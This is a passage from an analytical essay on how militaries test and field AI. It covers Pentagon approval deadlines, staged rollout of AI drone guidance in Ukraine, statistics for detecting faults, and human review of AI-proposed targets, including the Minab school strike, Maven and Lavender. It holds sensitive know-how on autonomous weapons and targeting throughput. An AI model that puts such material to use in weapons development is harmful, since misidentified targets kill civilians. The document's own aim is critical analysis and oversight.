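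Hegseth's impatience with the old procedures is partly justified. GAO found in July 2026 that the Pentagon still struggled to deliver technology quickly and within budget, which supports Plumb and Horowitz's complaint about slow adoption. Some checks also repeat earlier ones. Courtney explains that if the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to look at the Air Force's evidence. They would need some new trials, since turbines at sea fail in different ways, but they could save time by building on the old ones. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy for neglecting testing, but they also think many of the barriers it removed should have gone long ago.

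In a speech in November 2025, Hegseth summed up the policy as "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That trade makes sense when the acquisition risk is that the Pentagon wastes money on a disappointing product. It works less well when officials skip a test to save time, because an undiscovered fault is itself an operational risk to the soldiers who use the product and the civilians near its targets.

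### Thresholds that can survive a deadline

If the delivery date and the required quality are both fixed, the range of permitted tasks can still vary. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, proposes approving AI according to its use, with a separate procedure for each level of risk.

| Use | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Office work, such as summarising documents | Automated security scans and benchmarks | 72 hours |
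| Mission support, such as intelligence analysis, logistics and maintenance | Short review that builds on another service's certification | 15 days |
| Safety-critical use, such as targeting and autonomous weapons | Full "assurance case", a structured argument from test evidence that the system is trustworthy in stated conditions | No fixed limit |

Under Courtney's plan, a new model could reach office staff within days and be kept out of targeting until testers had finished. The plan would meet the 30-day rule for most uses and let the few available specialists concentrate on the dangerous ones.

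The boundaries between categories would need care, because a tool that summarises intelligence reports counts as mission support even though its summary may lead someone to add a building to a target list. Reviewers could avoid this problem by classifying each use by the most serious decision its output informs. Courtney also expects the services to resist a joint board with power over their certifications, and gives no estimate of the cost.

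*Readiness levels* offer a finer scale. NASA devised technology readiness levels, which the Pentagon also uses, to rate a technology's maturity from level 1, a basic principle, to level 9, a system proven in real operations. A version for AI might require a model to pass a hidden benchmark for its task, then match human analysts on past cases, then work with ordinary operators in an exercise against a cunning opponent. On day 30, officials would record the model's level and permit only the uses allowed at that level.

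The readiness level would have to apply to a model for a specific task, because a model that is ready to sort maintenance reports may not be ready to identify launchers. It should also fall when the supplier changes the model substantially, which rarely happens to a proven jet engine. Engineers can raise the level by testing before the deadline becomes pressing. GAO's July assessment argues that requiring mature technologies could help the Pentagon deliver weapons faster, since immature ones tend to cause delays later. A threshold can therefore save time over a whole programme even when it delays the start.

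*Continuous benchmarking* means running a standard set of tests before buying a system and repeating them while it is in use. The Federation of American Scientists proposes benchmarks for particular missions and regions, including tests in which specialists try to deceive the model. The results would go into a central repository so that officials could compare models and notice when one got worse. The proposal would add $10 million to the existing budget, a thirtieth of what Hegseth hoped to save each year by shrinking the operational test office. The Federation does not specify how often to repeat the tests and suggests that the Pentagon study the question.

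When time is short, testers can run the old and new models on the same 300 cases and look only at those where one is right and the other wrong. If there are 20 such cases and the new model is right in 15, it is probably better, because if the two were equally good, the new model would be right in at least 15 only about 2% of the time. This doesn't show that either model is good enough, so officials would still need an absolute threshold for dangerous tasks. They would also have to check whether the five mistakes only the new model made were worse than the 15 it avoided.

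Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because suppliers learn what scores well and questions leak into training data. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new cases that suppliers have not seen. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent centres at universities and federally funded laboratories, which would compare models with human analysts on classified data and repeat the tests for each new version. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test centres and a national repository of places and equipment that the military could use for testing.

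Such centres would have to collect cases, establish the right answers and agree the pass mark before a company releases its next model. Testers could then spend the 30 days running trials and investigating failures. If they first have to find suitable images, they will lose much of that time before the first trial.

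## Staged deployment during a war

Staged deployment can seem hard to justify in a war, because units that wait for a new system may lose people in the meantime. Ukraine is a hard test of the practice, since its forces have introduced drone software and a battle-management system while fighting for the country's existence. They still release much of this technology in steps, partly by choice and partly because factories cannot supply everyone at once.

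### How AI guidance reached the front

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by video, and Russian jammers often cut the radio link just before the drone arrives. With AI guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone steers it the rest of the way. A guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

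The company's TFL-1 module spread from a handful of drones to about 20 brigades. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that all ten launches in an early trial hit their targets and that army units asked for 30 more modules. The Nemesis brigade later bought 100. In *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan reports a pilot's estimate that about half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded.

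That drop probably occurred because the trial was easier than combat. Luck is a poor explanation, since a module that hit half the time would score ten out of ten in only about one trial in 1,000. The ten good launches justified sending some modules to the front, but they were a poor guide to how the modules would do there.

Orders for other companies' guidance also grew in steps. Auterion, a US-German software firm, contracted to supply 33,000 modules in 2025, ten times its previous order, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*. An Auterion representative told Janes (2026) that deliveries of 50,000 drones with its guidance began in July 2026. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

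Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, so 50,000 modules would last about a week if every drone carried one. Most units therefore had to wait, regardless of the testing policy. While production limits supply, sending the first modules to crews who report their results well does not delay the programme. A company can send a software update to every unit on the same day, however, so holding it back from most of them is a deliberate choice.

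The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a more formal step, in which seven companies' drone guidance was tested under the same rules. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the vehicle in two of three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended buying their products.

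A system that hits 80% of the time would pass this test about 90% of the time, one that hits 50% of the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 30% of the time would pass about one time in five. The test removes products that barely work and, like the blast tests for the MRAP vehicles, checks the essential function. It provides little evidence about which of the six products is best or how any of them copes with jamming.

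### How reports return and updates go out

A soldier whose ground robot fails can send the manufacturer a 15-second video through the messaging app Signal and, in ideal conditions, receive a fix within days. *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026) contrasts this with companies that sell mainly to Western governments, which may keep a production batch unchanged for months and test on their own ranges with their own pilots.

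Installing an update is usually quicker than finding the fault and collecting new data. The Fourth Law's updates take minutes to install, according to Litnarovych in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. CSIS found that when Russia introduces a new type of drone, the makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that detects aircraft, need about a week to gather enough recordings. They then update every sensor remotely.

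Helsing, a German company, had a harder time with its HX-2 attack drone. It announced a delivery of 6,000 in early 2025. According to Kyiv Post, Bloomberg saw a German defence ministry presentation from that November, which reported that only 25% of the drones had launched in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment. Helsing disputes Bloomberg's account, Chomsky reports in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*. If the 25% figure is right, at most one in four of the drones that crews carried to the front could have hit a target, however accurate they were.

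A reporter for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) watched a crew near Pokrovsk try Helsing's HX-2 drone. The motor didn't start at first, and clouds later forced the crew to give up. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, although Ukraine was to receive thousands. A smaller first order would have limited the waste if the design had proved poor. But the crew's sergeant said Helsing's earlier model also began badly, improved after feedback and now hits more than half of its targets in that area.

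#### How often the drones hit

CSIS's interviewees at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that AI guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. The Fourth Law's chief executive claims its module makes strikes two to four times as effective. Highly skilled pilots already succeed in 30–50% of strikes without AI guidance, according to CSIS, so they have less to gain from it. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

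None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. Companies want sales, so they have reason to report high figures, and crews may save guided drones for good weather, as the HX-2 crew did when it chose its flight by the forecast. The two combat estimates for particular models are both near 50%, which is a safer planning figure than 80%. The defence ministry also reports that successful AI-guided strikes have risen tenfold since the start of the year in which it ran its test, but this may be mostly because crews had more guided drones to fly.

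### How Delta grew

Delta is a digital map of the war that soldiers can open on a phone, tablet or laptop. It combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and other reports to show where enemy forces are. Ukrainian forces used it in particular operations from 2022, including the defence of Kyiv. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*, the defence minister ordered its use at every level in August 2025, after Delta passed a security check. Over the next two months, the number of units using it rose by only about 10%, which suggests the order mostly confirmed what units were already doing.

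Developers kept changing Delta while soldiers relied on it. Kreps (2025) writes in *AI on the Frontline* that updates arrived in days rather than months. New parts could still be released in stages. For example, an AI assistant that answers questions about using Delta went first to representatives of some units, whose feedback improved its answers, and then to all users. The assistant passes questions it cannot handle to the support team.

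Crews also send reports back through Delta. Early in 2026 a module called Mission Control replaced the paper forms on which they recorded drone missions. In June 2026 troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes, according to Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). Such a log can be used to compare versions of a drone's software only if it includes every miss and the version on each drone. Crews earn rewards for confirmed hits, so they have less reason to describe their failures carefully. Small Wars Journal's *The Invisible Force Multiplier* (2026) adds that informal solutions at the front fall outside formal reporting. When one unit finds a way around a fault, other units may therefore have to discover the fault themselves.

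### What can still be released in steps

Commanders who cannot hold back a whole system can still hold back parts of it. The most familiar way is *staging by unit*, as with the spread of TFL-1. The first crews should include some ordinary ones, because experts can make a difficult product look easy to use.

*Staging by place* means deploying a system first where failure does less harm. In 2024 the American company Shield AI demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance drone at a test range in Ukraine, with seven powerful jammers running. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an air-defence battery. CSIS reports that Ukraine then ordered more than 200 drones, at a time when the company could build 120 a year. A system that works in one place may fail in another, because hills affect radio signals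 and new Russian weapons reach some parts of the front first.

*Staging by target type* begins with objects that software can recognise easily and that civilians rarely occupy. NORDA tested Underdog on stationary objects before moving ones. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reports that many systems under development can identify vehicles, while a few, including one from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, can single out people. A tank is a military target wherever it is, but a person may be a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender. Good results against tanks therefore do not justify letting the same software select people as targets.

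*Staging by degree of autonomy* gives the software one more task at a time. The Fourth Law has a plan with five steps:

1. guiding a drone into a target that the pilot has chosen
2. dropping a bomb on such a target, so that the drone can return
3. finding targets
4. navigating without satellite signals
5. taking off and landing

When CSIS visited, the first step was in use at the front and the next two were in testing. A drone's autonomy can also grow within a single step. Early versions of Underdog steered the drone for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the fifth version could steer it for the last 2,000. At 20 metres a second, this increases the time in which a civilian might walk into the drone's path from 20 seconds to 100. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

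*Staging by reversibility* means first releasing the systems whose effects users can undo. A wrong answer from Delta's assistant wastes a few minutes. A unit can return to an older version of its guidance software, but it cannot recover a drone that has already exploded.

Deploying only a few weapons can still be a large step. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that in about mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their radio links, chose their own targets and killed Russian soldiers. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim. If it happened, the test used few drones but went straight to the highest degree of autonomy and the most sensitive type of target. Drones without a link may also leave no video or operator's log, so the developers may have learned little about whom the drones had hit.

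### What 300 missions can reveal

Suppose ten units receive an update and fly 30 missions each, which gives 300 trials. If a fault occurs independently in a share p of missions, the chance that it appears at least once in n missions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Size of the release | Fault in 2% of missions | Fault in 0.1% of missions |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, 30 missions | 45% | 3% |
| Ten units, 300 missions | 99.8% | 26% |
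| 100 units, 3,000 missions | almost 100% | 95% |

Ten units will almost certainly encounter the common fault but probably not the rare one. If crews fly three missions a day, this takes ten days. After a full release, the rare fault would occur about 200 times in the first month if crews flew 200,000 missions.

A fault can go unnoticed when half of all flights miss anyway. In 300 missions, about 150 should hit, and chance alone often moves that figure by nine or more. A fault that spoils 2% of flights at random removes only about three hits, so crews will recognise it only if it looks unusual, for example if the drone turns round. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. Engineers who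 watched only the hit rate would have needed many more flights to find that fault.

### When the enemy changes its jamming

The calculation assumes that the next 300 missions will resemble the first 300. Suppose instead that the drones fly 200 missions before Russian units change their jamming and 100 after it, and that the hit rate falls from 70% to 30%. The total is 170 hits, or 57%, which was not the true rate either before or after the change. If the new jamming causes a fault in 2% of missions, the crews have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once in those 100 missions. If the jamming changes the day after the trial ends, the trial cannot reveal the fault.

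If new jamming arrives at unpredictable times, once every T days on average, the chance that none arrives in t days is e^(−t/T). If it takes 15 days to fly the missions, read the reports and send out the update, the results have a 78% chance of still being valid at the end when new jamming arrives every 60 days on average, and a 37% chance when it arrives every 15 days. The interval has probably been shrinking, since Modern War Institute's *The Military Technological Arms Race in Ukraine* describes each innovation in the war as giving a shorter advantage than the one before.

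Test data can also be out of date by the time a system arrives. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which reflected wars with little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, so Russia could easily jam it in 2022. Delta's developers had a similar problem that year. They had trained AI models to spot Russian vehicles in roadside camera footage, and the models became much less useful once Russian forces left northern Ukraine. The developers switched to drone footage, and they now check models on images that are not in the training data, including some of tanks under netting or in bushes.

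During a trial, a force can leave some units on the old version and compare the two. If both versions suddenly hit less often, the enemy has probably changed something. If only the new version does worse, the update is the more likely cause, and the units using it can return to the old version. The comparison works only if crews record the date, place and version of each flight, and if both groups face similar conditions. The trial should continue at a small scale after the full release.

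Staged deployment has a drawback in war, because the enemy may learn from a few early drones how to resist the thousands that follow. The New York Times describes a Russian intelligence report on Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The analysts had taken apart a damaged Bumblebee from the front. If the enemy needs 60 days to counter a weapon after first seeing it, a 15-day combat trial uses up a quarter of that time. This is a reason to do as much testing as possible on a range in friendly territory.

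### Where release in steps fails

Drone guidance is well suited to staged deployment. Crews use it daily, one failure usually wastes one cheap drone, another drone often films the result, and engineers can send a correction quickly. If any of these conditions is missing, releasing to a few users first does less to protect the rest.

*Rare catastrophes* will usually not show up in a small trial. During a demonstration of Underdog, the test pilot turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the screen briefly showed the option of locking on to it. Suppose such a mistake led to an attack on a drone's own crew in one mission in 10,000. A trial of 300 missions would have a 3% chance of revealing the problem, while 200,000 missions a month would produce about 20 such attacks a month. Engineers could prevent most of them by blocking any lock near the launch point, and should do so without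 waiting for a trial to prove the need.

*Hidden errors* may never be reported. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and its Avengers software marks enemy equipment in them. Analysts can see a false alarm, but if Avengers misses a launcher and nobody else is watching, nobody will know about the error. Somebody has to look for such errors on purpose. If analysts check 300 randomly chosen clips in which Avengers marked nothing and find no equipment in any of them, they can estimate by the 3/n rule that it misses equipment in fewer than 1% of such clips.

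Linked systems can fail together. Ukraine's defence minister said that Delta would become "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*). If ten units share a server, their results are closer to one trial than to ten, and a bad change to the server could reach them all at once, as CrowdStrike's update did. Ukraine's forces have also used Kropyva, a separate program popular with artillery units, which they could fall back on if they keep it running. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) credits Ukraine's combat software with an open design that tolerates partial failure and works over poor connections. Moving all data through Delta could weaken that protection.

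A system meant for *a single decisive use* cannot be deployed in stages. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones it had hidden in trucks. Kreps notes that AI-assisted coordination of the drones went from prototype to battlefield within one campaign. Ukraine could not have tried the plan on one base first, because Russia would then have guarded the others. Planners of such an attack can rehearse its parts and give each drone a backup, but they cannot learn from early users.

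### Testing on people who did not agree to it

Unlike patients in a medical trial, conscripts usually cannot refuse to take part when their brigade receives a new drone, and nobody asks the civilians who live near its targets. Some of the benefit also goes to foreign companies, which can advertise a product as "tested in Ukraine". Buchatskiy and Honcharuk find that phrase applied both to months with front-line units and to a single flight in a field near Lviv. Some developers are uneasy too. "I think we created the monster," Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA, told The New York Times.

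Supporters of testing in combat reply that refusing to do so also leads to deaths. CSIS reports that crews with AI guidance often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and each launch gives the enemy another chance to find the crew. If each launch carried a one in 1,000 risk of a crew death, attacking 100 targets would lead to an average of 0.8 deaths with eight drones per target and 0.2 with two. Withholding the guidance until it was perfect would therefore lead to the deaths of soldiers who had not agreed to that either.

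This argument is strong for soldiers, who take the risk and gain the protection. It is weaker for civilians, especially those under occupation, who may be hit by mistake and have no say in Ukraine's decisions. It also justifies only tests that cannot be done elsewhere. For example, a company can test whether a motor starts reliably, even in cold rain, without sending a crew within reach of Russian drones.

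A commander can ask whether the unit would use the system on this mission even if nobody were collecting data. If so, the crew is using the best weapon it has, and recording the result adds little risk. If the mission exists mainly to produce data, the commander owes the crew a warning about what is still unknown and a real chance to refuse. Civilians cannot be given that chance, so such missions should take place only where no civilians are present. Leaving some units on the old version for comparison is fair while nobody knows which version is better. Once the evidence is clear, every unit should get the better one.

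## Human approval of targets proposed by AI

Armed forces that field targeting software before testing it thoroughly depend heavily on the people who approve its targets. Pentagon officials stress that Maven, the platform US Central Command used against Iran, does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that such approval may not be enough. Approvers can stop a mistaken attack only if they have enough time to examine the target and a way to tell that the software is wrong.

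### How many minutes each target gets

Maven combines feeds from drones, radar and satellites, and its algorithms pick out objects in the images. Before 2026, 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

The Iran campaign began with roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, Kane and Chaudhry report, citing Pentagon data. That is an average of 342 strikes a day. They also cite a claim from the book *Project Maven* that the programme has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day.

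If R reviewers each work H hours a day and examine T targets a day between them, each target gets an average of 60RH/T minutes of review. The table assumes that each reviewer works ten hours a day.

| Targets a day | 20 reviewers | 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (campaign average) | 35 minutes | almost 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| 5,000 | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |

The table also assumes that one person reviews each target, that reviewers do nothing else, and that each strike has its own target. Several strikes may hit one target, which would leave more time for each review. The figure of 20 reviewers comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, and Central Command may have had many more. Planners had probably examined some targets before the war. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review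 each target (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

Twelve minutes may be enough to confirm that a radar stands in open desert, but it may not be enough to find out that a building's use has changed. Adding reviewers also helps less if one commander has to approve every target. A commander who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each.

Speed can increase the number of mistaken attacks even if the software's accuracy stays the same. Suppose 2% of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian and reviewers catch 80% of those, so four get through. If the list grows to 5,000 and hurried reviewers catch only 50%, 50 get through. In the first case, a second reviewer who independently caught 80% of the remaining mistakes would reduce the four to about one. If both reviewers relied on the same mistaken record, the second would catch nothing more.

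### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International puts the death toll at 156, including more than 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

Independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the strike's intended point of impact and that the damage did not come from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard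 than a criminal court would apply, and the White House rejects the report.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Two officials said in March that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that US forces carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's findings.

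Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials and satellite images. Images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). US records still listed the site as a military facility. Drawing on Bloomberg, Chennamkulath writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) that some analysts had noticed the changes but that the information never reached the main targeting database.

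The officials also allege that senior commanders, in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources attributed the decision to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

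#### Whether AI played a part

In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame. It also reported that Claude, whose military use Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing, does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

Bloomberg later reported that Maven's recommendations for the first day included the school site and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person made the final decision. His opinion is compatible with Bloomberg's account, which does not describe the software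 as ordering the attack.

If these accounts are right, the original mistake was an outdated record, which Maven passed on. No public evidence shows that a model misread an image of the school, or that the school would have been safe without AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after US databases lacked its new address. AI may still have made the mistake in Minab more likely to lead to an attack, by leaving staff less time to question the record and giving them a recommendation that seemed to confirm it.

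The alleged failure of human approval is clearer than any failure of the software. Commanders decided to go ahead despite an automatic warning to check again. Another signature would have helped only if the signer had looked at a recent image or insisted that someone respond to the warning.

### Earlier evidence on Maven

A different problem is that software can correctly detect a vehicle without showing the commander who is inside. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim.

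Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction there in December 2017. The comparison cannot show that Maven caused harm either, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven aided. Pentagon data published in 2024 suggest that Maven could cause harm by misidentifying objects. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%, half its overall rate, Air Force Times reports. A reviewer therefore needs to know when conditions make the software less accurate.

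### Lavender and Gospel

Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Lavender and Gospel. Lavender helps identify people suspected of being militants, while Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system called Lavender. The officers alleged that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that an internal check of several hundred had found about 10% to be mistaken. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

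The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before an attack. They say this only in a footnote, and outsiders cannot inspect the records that would settle the matter.

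The dispute over review time matters, but it may not be the main issue. If one in ten of 37,000 names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 mistakes. Checking each name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours in total. Checking each for an hour would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. That would have been a heavy workload in the first weeks of the war, but possible for targets who posed no immediate danger.

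If Kahn and colleagues are right, longer reviews might not have helped much. If the rules let soldiers attack anyone who is 90% likely to be a militant, a careful analyst who follows those rules will still approve up to one mistaken target in ten. The remedy would be to require more confidence, which only commanders can order.

Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new technology produced 100 in a day. +972 and Local Call reported in November 2023 that a former officer compared the system to a factory for assassinations. The outlets gave no error rate or review time for Gospel like those reported for Lavender.

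The military replied that Gospel gives recommendations to an analyst, and that the goal is for the machine's recommendation to match a person's identification completely. A complete match is a poor measure of safety because it could mean either that the software is excellent or that analysts have stopped disagreeing with it.

### Whether people defer to software

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss something because no alarm sounded. In 2003, Patriot missile operators showed how dangerous it can be, but few experiments have studied it in military personnel.

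Kahn and colleagues showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, ten images of aircraft and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Cadets had seven or ten seconds per image. In most rounds they then received advice, which they thought came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong half the time, at random. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 people aged 25 or under, all with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

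In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

The adjustment matters because people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice, and the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about the same as guessing. Cadets got 77% right. Cadets also had more AI training and took the survey three years after the public did, so the comparison cannot show which difference made them less deferential. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved training was the cause.

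Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they heard that testing was unfinished. Members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. An honest label on a system that reaches troops before testing is finished may therefore make trained users more careful. But the labels in the experiment were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a false assurance of testing would presumably have influenced cadets just as much.

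The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the number of trials is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include trials in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

#### From a survey to a command post

Officers at war might not do as well as the cadets. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing Maven's list starts with the recommendation. The cadets also judged ten images, not hundreds, and no superior was waiting for a result. The survey could not measure failures to act when the software gave no warning.

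The cadets' AI was also wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 500 sound targets in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be a school. More accurate software could therefore propose fewer bad targets while making reviewers less likely to catch those that remain.

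In the easier rounds, cadets could find the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide. An officer reading an outdated file has nothing similar to check it against. Unlike the cadets, though, officers have experience, colleagues to consult and often more than ten seconds to decide. The experiment is good evidence that deference varies between groups and may respond to training, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many mistakes a command post would catch.

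### What the law requires before an attack

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to minimise harm to civilians, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. When in doubt, they must presume that a building such as a school is not in military use. Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but both accept this duty as customary law.

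Many states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A faster enemy can reduce what is feasible, and the law does not require checks that nobody has time to make. If a launcher is minutes from firing at a city, a commander who waits an hour for another satellite image may cause more civilian deaths than one who acts on good but incomplete evidence.

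Supporters of a fast campaign can extend this argument to an opening attack. Hitting many targets at once may prevent the enemy from hiding its missiles or firing them at the attacker's troops. Protecting those troops is a military consideration, even if the attacker chose when the war began.

The other side can answer that American planners could have verified fixed buildings in Iran before the war, just as they could have tested their software. Software that cuts hours of work to minutes should also make more checks feasible, because analysts can use some of the saved time to do them. If a force could reduce its duty to verify targets by producing them faster than it could check them, the duty would be weakest in the largest bombing campaigns.

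The second argument is stronger for most fixed targets. Time pressure should count when a particular target could do harm or escape before the check is finished, not merely because the target is on the same list as a missile launcher. A building that has been in a database for more than ten years will seldom qualify, although one where a commander is staying for a single night might.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence in Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and Amnesty International reaches a similar conclusion. The alleged warnings support this conclusion, since a reminder to check a target again is evidence that someone thought the check worthwhile. The number of other targets with the same warning would also matter, because checking ten sites might take a day, while checking thousands might take weeks. Even with thousands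 to check, the United States could have started with those near homes and schools, or removed unchecked sites from the first day's list.

### Making approval a real check

Commanders can strengthen human approval in several ways, each of which has a military cost.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time for each target | Approval by habit | Mobile targets may escape |
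| Recent evidence from an independent source | Outdated or mistaken records | Less surveillance and analysis for other missions |
| First judgement made without seeing the AI's advice | Deference to the software | Slower reviews |
| Audits of random samples | Faults that affect many targets | Analysts' time, and delay if they find a fault |
| Limit on approvals per day | More targets than people can examine | Fewer strikes when surprise matters most |
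| Warnings that only a named commander can override, in writing | Ignored alerts | Some genuine targets wait or drop off the list |

A minimum review time is the easiest rule to write, but it is also the easiest to satisfy without doing anything useful, because a reviewer can just wait. With a minimum of 15 minutes per target, 20 people each working ten hours could approve at most 800 targets a day. The rule would help most if reviewers had to spend the time looking at something new, such as a recent image.

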